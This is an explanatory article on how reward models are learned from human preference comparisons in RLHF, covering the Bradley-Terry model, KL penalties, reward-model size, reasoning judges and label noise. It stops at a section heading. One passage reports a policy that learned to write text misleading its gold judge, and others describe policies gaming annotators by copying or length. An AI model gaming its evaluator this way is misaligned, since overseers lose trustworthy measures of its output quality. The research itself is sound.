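# Model capacity, preference data and inductive bias in learning rewards from human feedback

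## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write a formula for one. People compare pairs of outputs, a model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system so that its outputs score well under that model. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) set out the version for language models that most later work follows, and it became a standard part of training commercial chat assistants.

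The policy is the system being trained, treated as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over possible outputs. The reward model is the learned function that scores an output with a single number. The policy's training depends on that score, so mistakes in the reward model lead to mistakes in the policy's behaviour, which are often larger.

### Collecting preference pairs

There are two reasons to ask people for comparisons, even though a score out of ten would carry more information. Ziegler and colleagues tried absolute scores early on and found that people could not give them consistently, and experiments on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful.

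The best-known example of the full pipeline is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe its three training steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts, which produced a reasonable starting policy. Next, for some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' outputs from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the team fitted a reward model to them. Finally, the team trained the policy with reinforcement learning against the reward model, using 31,000 prompts without human labels.

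*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a preference pair from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The pair records this preference but not the reason for it. The correct name, the caveat and the greater length could each have contributed.

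Some of what annotators do express is also lost before training. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes projects that asked annotators to rate on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one output, then reduced the rating to a binary label. Lambert also warns that a "chosen" output is not necessarily correct, because annotators only preferred it to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

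### Turning pairs into scores

The step from labels to numbers needs an assumption about how preferences relate to rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring output $y_1$ to output $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

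Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the formula's derivation to older work on how people choose among discrete options. The derivation assumes that an annotator perceives each output's reward plus random noise, and picks the output with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula.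 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that other noise distributions give other curves and other training losses. The logistic shape is therefore more a modelling convenience than a discovery about human judgement. The same is true of the assumption that all annotators share a single reward, which is harder to defend when they really disagree.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

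$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

With the gap of 1 above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, mostly by correcting the gap in pairs where the rejected answer has the higher reward.

If 100 annotators judged this same pair and 73 chose the Ramaphosa answer, the average loss would be lowest at a score gap of log(73/27), or about 0.99. The gap therefore reflects how often people prefer one output to the other, not necessarily how much better it is. If all 100 chose the same answer, widening the gap would always lower the loss slightly, so only the other training pairs, the limits of the model or the end of training would stop the gap from growing.

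### What the reward model is made of

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a model already fine-tuned to write summaries and added a scalar head, a randomly initialised linear layer that produces one number. The network turns the prompt $x$ and output $y$ into a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and the head takes a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\eta$ holds the weights. Liu and colleagues report that this list contains 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3.

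If the features stayed fixed, this would be logistic regression on the difference between two feature lists, a well-understood method. In practice, training adjusts the whole network, including the features. But tens of thousands of comparisons are very little data next to the pretraining text, so they probably do more to select among features the network already computes than to create new ones.

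The reward model doesn't have to be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

### Comparisons fix only differences

Add 100 to both scores in the example, making them 102 and 101. The gap is still 1, the predicted probability is still 73%, and the loss on every label stays where it was. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state the general fact: if two reward functions differ by an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, then

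$$\big[r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

and no quantity of comparison data can tell them apart.

The shift can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a poem 4 and a piece of tax advice 2, but annotators compared poems only with poems and tax advice only with tax advice. Their labels then give no reason to conclude that the poem is better. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of one reference output makes the best-fitting reward unique, given enough comparisons to link the other outputs to it. Practitioners instead subtract one constant from every score. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations. This makes the scores easier to read, but the shift can still differ between prompts.

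### Optimising the policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy to produce whatever scores highest. Ziegler and colleagues expected that to produce incoherent text in their experiments, and the standard objective includes a brake:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, with its strength set by $\beta$. The divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ over outputs $y$ drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and is usually measured in nats.

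Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep text coherent and on topic in their story-continuation experiments, where annotators judged only style.

The objective has an exact solution, which Chen and colleagues write as

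$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In words: take the reference policy and multiply the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A constant added to every score for a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and cancels, so the ambiguity of the previous section does no harm to the ideal policy. If the reference policy gives the two South African answers equal probability and the gap is 1, then $\beta = 1$ produces the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, $\beta = 0.5$ produces it 88% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$ produces it practically always.

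The same formula shows how one bad score can make a rare output common. If the reference policy gives a certain odd output 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above everything else, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ gives that output 60% of the time.

In practice, training only approximates this solution, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples outputs, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum in a simple test case and found that their policy was still well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption but needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

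### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, with no further training of the policy. It draws $n$ outputs from the reference policy, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers like this method because a bad result must come from the reward model or the pool of samples, rather than from a reinforcement learning run that went wrong.

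Best-of-n also moves the output distribution away from the reference policy, and the usual formula for the divergence between them is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This gives 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1000$. The value grows slowly, reaching only 10 nats at $n = 60{,}000$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can badly overstate the divergence when a policy has few distinct outputs to choose from. In one of its examples, the exact divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit.

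### A gold reward in place of people

Someone has to judge the new outputs to find out whether optimisation has helped, but human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point along hundreds of training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true objective. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models' scores, the proxy reward. Since the gold model can score any output at almost no cost, they could track the gold and proxy rewards side by side.

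Ziegler and colleagues had already tried something similar, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the annotator. This was useful for testing the method, since a policy trained on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated judgements did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. But the classifier was a poor substitute for people. Human judges preferred the policy trained on human feedback to the classifier-trained one in 77% of cases.

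*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies this device by analogy. A small proxy imitates a large gold model, just as a large reward model imitates the far more complicated reward in people's heads, which generally lies outside anything the model can represent. The analogy seems fair for questions about model size and amount of data, but it is weaker for questions about labels. Gao and colleagues always marked the output with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels contained no mistakes or disagreement, and the gold reward was itself the output of a language model with a scalar head. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a later study of reward models that write out verdicts, trained its gold model on preferences inferred from Reddit votes and describes it as a learned anchor, not an independent measure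 of good writing.

Experimenters also choose how hard the problem is when they pair a proxy with a gold model. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an off-the-shelf proxy agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of test pairs. The same proxy agreed on 85.7% after training on gold labels, and a larger proxy agreed on 95.2%. Results from one pairing may not carry over to another.

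### Intentions, labels and predictions

"Human preferences" can mean what people intend, what annotators record, or what the reward model predicts. Much confusion about RLHF comes from switching between these meanings.

In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the annotators' labels did not match what the researchers wanted. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The trained policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. On the Reddit posts, annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. InstructGPT's labels could also differ from what users wanted, because the contractors who judged outputs usually had not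 written the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted.

The gap between labels and predictions is the easier of the two to measure. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators who had supplied the training labels, and 69.6% of those made by annotators held out of training. These figures don't measure the first gap. A reward model that predicted every label in the copying experiment would still have learned the wrong reward.

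A reward model has limits even as a model of the labels. Stiennon and colleagues said that theirs had limited capacity and had trained on few comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. When they optimised hard against an earlier version, annotators came to like the results less, an effect known as overoptimisation. A learned reward can differ from the intended one for four reasons. The reward model may be unable to represent the intended reward, however much data it gets. The labels may be wrong, or too few to outweigh chance. The optimised policy may produce outputs unlike any that annotators compared, so the labels provide little information about how to score them. Finally, several rewards may fit the labels equally well, and the learner's inductive bias may lead it to the wrong one, such as a reward for length when annotators cared about substance.

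## What a reward model can represent

A reward model's expressiveness is the set of reward functions it can compute. If $r_\theta$ is the function that results when the model's weights take the values $\theta$, the set is

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, r_\theta : \theta \in \Theta \,\}$$

where $\Theta$ contains every allowed setting of the weights. Training picks one function from this set. If no function in it matches the intended reward, even after adding a constant for each prompt, more comparisons can at best lead training to the closest substitute.

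Suppose annotators prefer long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones. A reward model with two features, length and difficulty, gives each answer the score $\eta_1 \ell + \eta_2 d$, where $\ell$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and $d$ is 1 for a hard question and 0 for an easy one. Two answers to the same question have the same $d$, so the long answer's score minus the short answer's is always $\eta_1$. The model therefore scores long answers higher on every question or on none. Adding the product $\ell d$ as a feature lets the preference depend on difficulty. For example, the score $-2\ell + 4\ell d$ puts short answers 2 points ahead on easy questions and long answers 2 points ahead on hard ones.

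### Size, features and form of output

"More expressive" can mean that a reward model has more parameters, richer internal features or a different form of output. These often change together when someone swaps one model for another, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

Parameter count matters mostly because it affects which features a model can represent. The toy model needed only one extra weight because that weight was on the right feature. A thousand extra weights on features that depend only on length would not have helped.

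In a scalar-head reward model, those features come largely from pretraining. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) points out that the head's weights depend entirely on the preference data, so it freezes the network and updates only the head as the policy changes. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) goes further, with a reward model that applies linear functions to a language model's internal activations. This model beat ordinary reward models with less than 0.005% of their parameters. That figure somewhat overstates the saving because it leaves out the large network that computes the activations, but the result suggests that the last step can be simple when the features are good.

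Models of similar size can also have quite different features. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared base models within narrow size bands. The best ones outperformed Llama 3, the usual choice, by up to about 14% on RewardBench, a public test of about 3,000 preference pairs.

*RRC* (2026) divides reward models by form of output into discriminative models, which end in a scalar head, and generative models, which keep the language model's output layer and write their judgement as text. A generative reward model, often called a judge, may write a number for one output or a verdict on a pair, and it may write out its reasoning first.

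A model that takes both outputs as input and predicts which is preferred can represent preferences that a scalar reward model cannot. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each pair's scores differ by about 1, so A's score exceeds C's by about 2, and the scalar model must predict that annotators prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences. Such cycles can appear when a dataset pools people with different tastes.

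A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring uses more computation than a scalar head, which produces its score after one pass through the network. The judge can use the extra computation to work through intermediate steps, such as checking a sum. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate a gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at three levels of reasoning effort. Judges that wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average reached agreement scores of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

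### Approximation error and estimation error

Let $L(r)$ be the average loss of a reward function on new comparisons, $r^*$ the true reward, $r_{\mathcal{F}}$ the best function in the model's set and $\hat r$ the one that training found. The excess loss splits into two parts:

$$L(\hat r) - L(r^*) = \underbrace{L(\hat r) - L(r_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{L(r_{\mathcal{F}}) - L(r^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

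A reward model has approximation error when the set of functions it can represent lacks the right one, and estimation error because training chooses from that set using limited, noisy data.

In the toy example, suppose half the questions are hard and the gaps of 2 points are real, so annotators choose the suitable length 88% of the time. Even the true reward has an average loss of 0.37, because annotators are inconsistent. Without the product feature, the best available model gives every answer the same score and has a loss of 0.69. Its approximation error is about 0.33, which a million more labels would not reduce.

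When a set contains the true reward and comparisons greatly outnumber weights, the expected estimation error is about $k/2n$ for $k$ weights and $n$ comparisons, by a standard statistical result. With 1,000 comparisons, including the product feature adds about 0.0005 to the estimation error and removes 0.33 of approximation error. Including a hundred features that annotators ignore would add about 0.05 to the estimation error without reducing the approximation error.

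The most flexible reward model is a table with a separate score for every possible output. It can represent any scalar reward, so its approximation error is zero, but it cannot score an output that nobody has compared. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that estimating $N$ separate scores takes on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Public chatbot leaderboards have more than enough, and one has 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. RLHF datasets often compare each output only once, which gives $N/2$ comparisons. Reward models can work with so few because outputs share features, so a label on one pair also affects the scores of others.

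### Why the textbook curve misleads

In the textbook account, error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the set of functions grows. It first falls because approximation error shrinks, then rises as estimation error begins to dominate. Large neural networks often depart from this curve. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes double descent, in which test error peaks and then falls again as models grow. A large network can fit every training label, including the noise, and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. But fitting the noise can also make predictions clearly worse, and at the peak in test error they can fail everywhere.

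*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces both effects in simple linear models and explains them with soft inductive biases. A large set of possible functions does little harm if the learner favours some of them and uses others only when the data require it. Pretraining probably gives reward models a similar bias, so the number of weights overstates how freely they fit labels. They still overfit, however. When Liu and colleagues trained judges to output a score directly, the judges performed best after only one or two passes through the data.

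Sun and colleagues proved what may be the first error bound for neural-network Bradley–Terry models. They treat the features as fixed and train a small network on top. Leaving out the network's depth and some logarithmic factors, the error in predicted preference probabilities shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of features, $\beta$ the smoothness of the true reward, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, a measure of how rarely the data contain near-certain preferences. The proof adds up an approximation term, an estimation term and a shortfall for training that misses the best weights. To balance the first two, the network has to grow with the dataset, though more slowly. With 10 features, $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, ten times as many comparisons call for about five times as many weights and roughly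 halve the error.

With 768 features, as in the smallest GPT-2, the same formula requires about $10^{58}$ times as many comparisons to halve the error. Reward models learn faster than that, presumably because the rewards people care about depend on a few directions in feature space that pretraining has made easy to find. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is some function of the features. If a true answer and a false one produce identical features, any network on top of those features will give them the same reward.

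More recent experiments suggest that extra data improves performance in much the same way at different model sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared scalar proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on noiseless preferences. At every size, the best of four candidate formulas was one in which performance rises very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

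### Evidence on reward-model size

Gao and colleagues' largest reward model had 3 billion parameters, and later experiments have gone up to 72 billion. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar-head models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, labeling the answer with more net votes as preferred. How much size helped depended on what the test measured.

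On tests with planted errors or off-topic answers, more training data steadily lowered the loss at every model size. On coding, mathematics and factual questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalise at all, the 7-billion model improved on some tests but got worse on harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all of them. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't lower the loss at any size, and the 7- and 72-billion models were about level. This was partly because the 72-billion model relied less on length and formatting, which many of the test labels favoured. After correcting for style, Wang and colleagues found the 72-billion model ahead on two of the three subjective tests. Extra capacity seems to help most when recognising the better answer takes knowledge, but it can't correct for a difference between the preferences in the training labels and those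 in the test labels.

Larger reward models also tend to train better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy earned higher scores mainly by writing longer answers. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter model was about 3 percentage points more accurate on competition mathematics, while coding results differed by less than 1 point. Unlike the large reward model, the small one also needed a KL penalty and other stabilising measures to keep training from collapsing early.

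Returns from enlarging a reward model usually diminish. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), a policy that answers questions about images scored 69.1 on the V* benchmark before training. Training with reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters raised the score to 80.1, 85.9, 88.0 and 90.1, respectively. For generated video, *SoliReward* (2025) reports a large gain in reward-model accuracy from 1 to 8 billion parameters and little from 8 to 14 billion. At 14 billion, the gap between the scores of good and bad videos also shrank on unfamiliar data, a possible sign of overfitting. *RewardDance* (2025), which covers both image and video generation, found gains in output quality across reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters.

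Small models sometimes match much larger ones. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) describes models with as few as 400 million parameters that are competitive with ones more than 175 times larger at judging reasoning and safety. These models are specialists, and the researchers couldn't build a single small model that did well in every domain. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a policy trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model for code reached an average benchmark score of 35.4, compared with 33.2 for a 7-billion rival and 29.3 for an 8-billion one. CodeScaler's own 4- and 8-billion versions reached 37.2 and 38.6. Despite its better results in policy training, the 1.7-billion model was worse than both rivals at picking the best of eight programs.

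Larger reward models usually score higher when the data and model family are held fixed, but a better base model or dataset can outweigh a large difference in parameters. In the results that *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) collects, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model averages 81.4 over three benchmarks, while an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model averages 76.9. The two differ in base model and training data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that capacity is unimportant.

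### Direct answers against written reasoning

On fixed test sets, generative reward models have a modest and uneven advantage. *GRAM* (2025) found that scalar-head models did better on data like their training data, while generative models did better on unfamiliar data. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a comparison on school mathematics in which picking the best of 16 answers gave 93.4% accuracy with a generative model and 91.0% with a scalar one. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that models which write a critique before scoring don't consistently beat scalar models. However, its own 14-billion-parameter model, which reasons in two rounds, averaged 84.2, compared with 78.8 for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model.

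Policy training is a harder test, because the policy's outputs change in response to the judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov ran this test on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, and it agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its labels on about 21,800 pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in two formats. Answer-Only judges named the better story immediately, while Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first.

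The researchers used each judge to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the update favoured the winner. The researchers dropped pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps they saved a sample of the policy's stories, and they used the gold judge's comparisons of these samples to compute an Elo rating for each stage of training. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

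Making the judge larger than the policy still improved results. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, Answer-Only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced peak ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. Thinking judges improved less consistently with size, and the 8-billion judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion one, 1507 to 1451. In a formula fitted to the Answer-Only runs, each doubling of judge size adds 136 points and each doubling of policy size adds 176. The formula was fitted to 16 configurations, so it is better as a summary than as a forecast.

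Thinking judges were more accurate on the fixed validation pairs at every size, yet Answer-Only judges gave higher peak policy quality in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-Only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
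| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the leads have intervals entirely above zero. The intervals reflect chance variation in the recorded comparisons but not differences between repeated training runs. Policies trained by Thinking judges also lost an average of 130 points after their peak, compared with 60.

A comparison of judges from one training run supports the same conclusion. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge every 50 steps. Its accuracy on fixed data rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 judge trained a better policy than the step-300 judge.

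Part of the explanation may be that accuracy measures how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. If $\Delta$ is how much more the policy favours the better story than the reference policy does, in log-probability, then reversing the label changes the gradient of the DPO loss by $\beta \nabla \Delta$, which differs from pair to pair. Suppose one judge makes scattered errors and another makes equally many, all in favour of sentimental endings. The first judge's errors would partly cancel, while the second's would keep pushing the policy towards sentimental endings. Raychev and colleagues didn't have the data to measure whether something like this happened.

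Factors other than reasoning itself may explain the result. The gold judge was an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared preferences with the Answer-Only judges. The training methods also differed, as Answer-Only judges learned directly from labelled verdicts, while Thinking judges learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Another judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, preferred the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. No people judged the stories. A high rating also didn't guarantee variety, since in one setting 94% of the Answer-Only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

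Liu and colleagues, using a gold judge from a different family, found an advantage for reasoning judges. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept gaining gold reward, while those trained with non-reasoning judges eventually lost it at every judge size, though larger judges led to higher peaks and later declines. But the researchers read the outputs and found that the Llama policy with the most striking gains had learned to write text that misled the gold judge, so the high gold scores were poor evidence of better answers. The same tricks also worked on GPT-4.1.

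The two studies' results are more similar when the training methods match. Liu and colleagues' successful judges were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues had, the resulting policies overoptimised much like those trained against judges without reasoning. The imitation step is hard to reproduce with human feedback because people usually record their choice but not their reasoning. Agreement on fixed data was a poor predictor of overoptimisation. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, given written marking criteria for each prompt, scored 89.7 for agreement, slightly above the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 89.3, but its policies still overoptimised.

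## Errors in the labels

A reward model that can represent the intended reward can still learn the wrong one from bad labels. Label quality is how closely the recorded preferences match the judgements they should record. Some errors are random, such as clicking the wrong button, and are equally likely on any pair. Others depend on difficulty and are common when two answers are almost equally good but rare when one is plainly worse. Annotators can also share a bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, which pushes many labels in the same direction.

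More labels average out random errors but don't remove a bias that annotators share. Suppose a short answer deserves a score 1 point above a long one, but annotators' preference for length adds 1.5 points to the long one. They choose the short answer with probability $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 38%. A single label is wrong 62% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong more than 99% of the time. With unlimited labels of this kind, a reward model would learn the intended reward plus a bonus for length. The annotators in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments who favoured copied summaries had a bias like this.

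A bias does less harm when it is unrelated to the content of the outputs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Part of that gap may have come from stronger models supplying the second response more often. If the order is random, though, a preference for the second position favors good and bad answers equally, so it acts like random label flips. This may also explain a result in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trained reward models on ratings of preference strength. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with unaltered ratings and between 80.8% and 84.6% with systematically shifted ones. Random labels reduced accuracy more than these shifts did.

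### How random flips distort the scores

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $e$ be the flip rate, the chance that the recorded label is the reverse of the true one. A label favours $y_1$ if the annotator preferred $y_1$ and no flip occurred, or preferred $y_2$ and one did. The observed probability is therefore

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

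Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. Flips pull every preference towards an even split, but the better output still gets more than half the labels if $e$ is below one half. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the best-fitting DPO policy on flipped labels predicts exactly $q$, so its prediction error is largest on the clearest pairs.

Flips also break the Bradley–Terry model, in which score gaps are log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, and must add up. Take three outputs, A, B and C, whose true scores are 1 point apart, with 20% flips:

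| Pair | True gap | True preference | Observed preference | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| B over C | 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| A over C | 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |

The two smaller gaps add up to 1.14, but the labels give 0.99 for the outer pair, so no three scores can match all the labels, even with unlimited data. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit puts neighbouring outputs about 0.52 apart.

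Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps the most. At a 20% flip rate, the observed preference can't exceed 80%, so the log-odds can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39. An answer 5 points worse than its rival therefore appears only 1.36 points worse. It looks about 2.4 times as bad as an answer 1 point worse, when it should look five times as bad. If all gaps shrank by half, the effect on the ideal policy would be the same as doubling the KL penalty, and halving $\beta$ would undo it, but no single change to $\beta$ can undo uneven shrinkage.

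### How much extra data flips cost

Someone who knows the flip rate can recover the true preference from the observed one, since $p = (q-e)/(1-2e)$. But dividing by $1-2e$ also magnifies the sampling error in $q$. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping the same precision takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many:

| Flip rate | Labels needed per clean label |
|---|---|
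| 5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |

These figures are for pairs on which preferences are close to even. Flips have a larger effect on lopsided pairs, because they outnumber the few genuine labels that favor the less preferred response. For a true gap of 2 and 20% flips, the factor is about 5.2.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same dependence on the flip rate for a corrected version of DPO. Their bound on the error in the policy's parameters is proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. If $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ is the usual loss for a label that prefers $w$ to $l$, their corrected loss is

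$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

When 20% of labels are flipped, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over possible flips, it equals the loss on clean labels. The correction removes the distortion in the scores, but training still needs more data than it would with clean labels.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. On 100 prompts, three annotators preferred the DPO policy's answers to those of the model before preference training 63% of the time, and preferred the answers of two noise-corrected versions 68% and 69% of the time. So even labels this noisy were of some use, and correcting for the noise improved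 results modestly.

### Finding out how noisy the labels are

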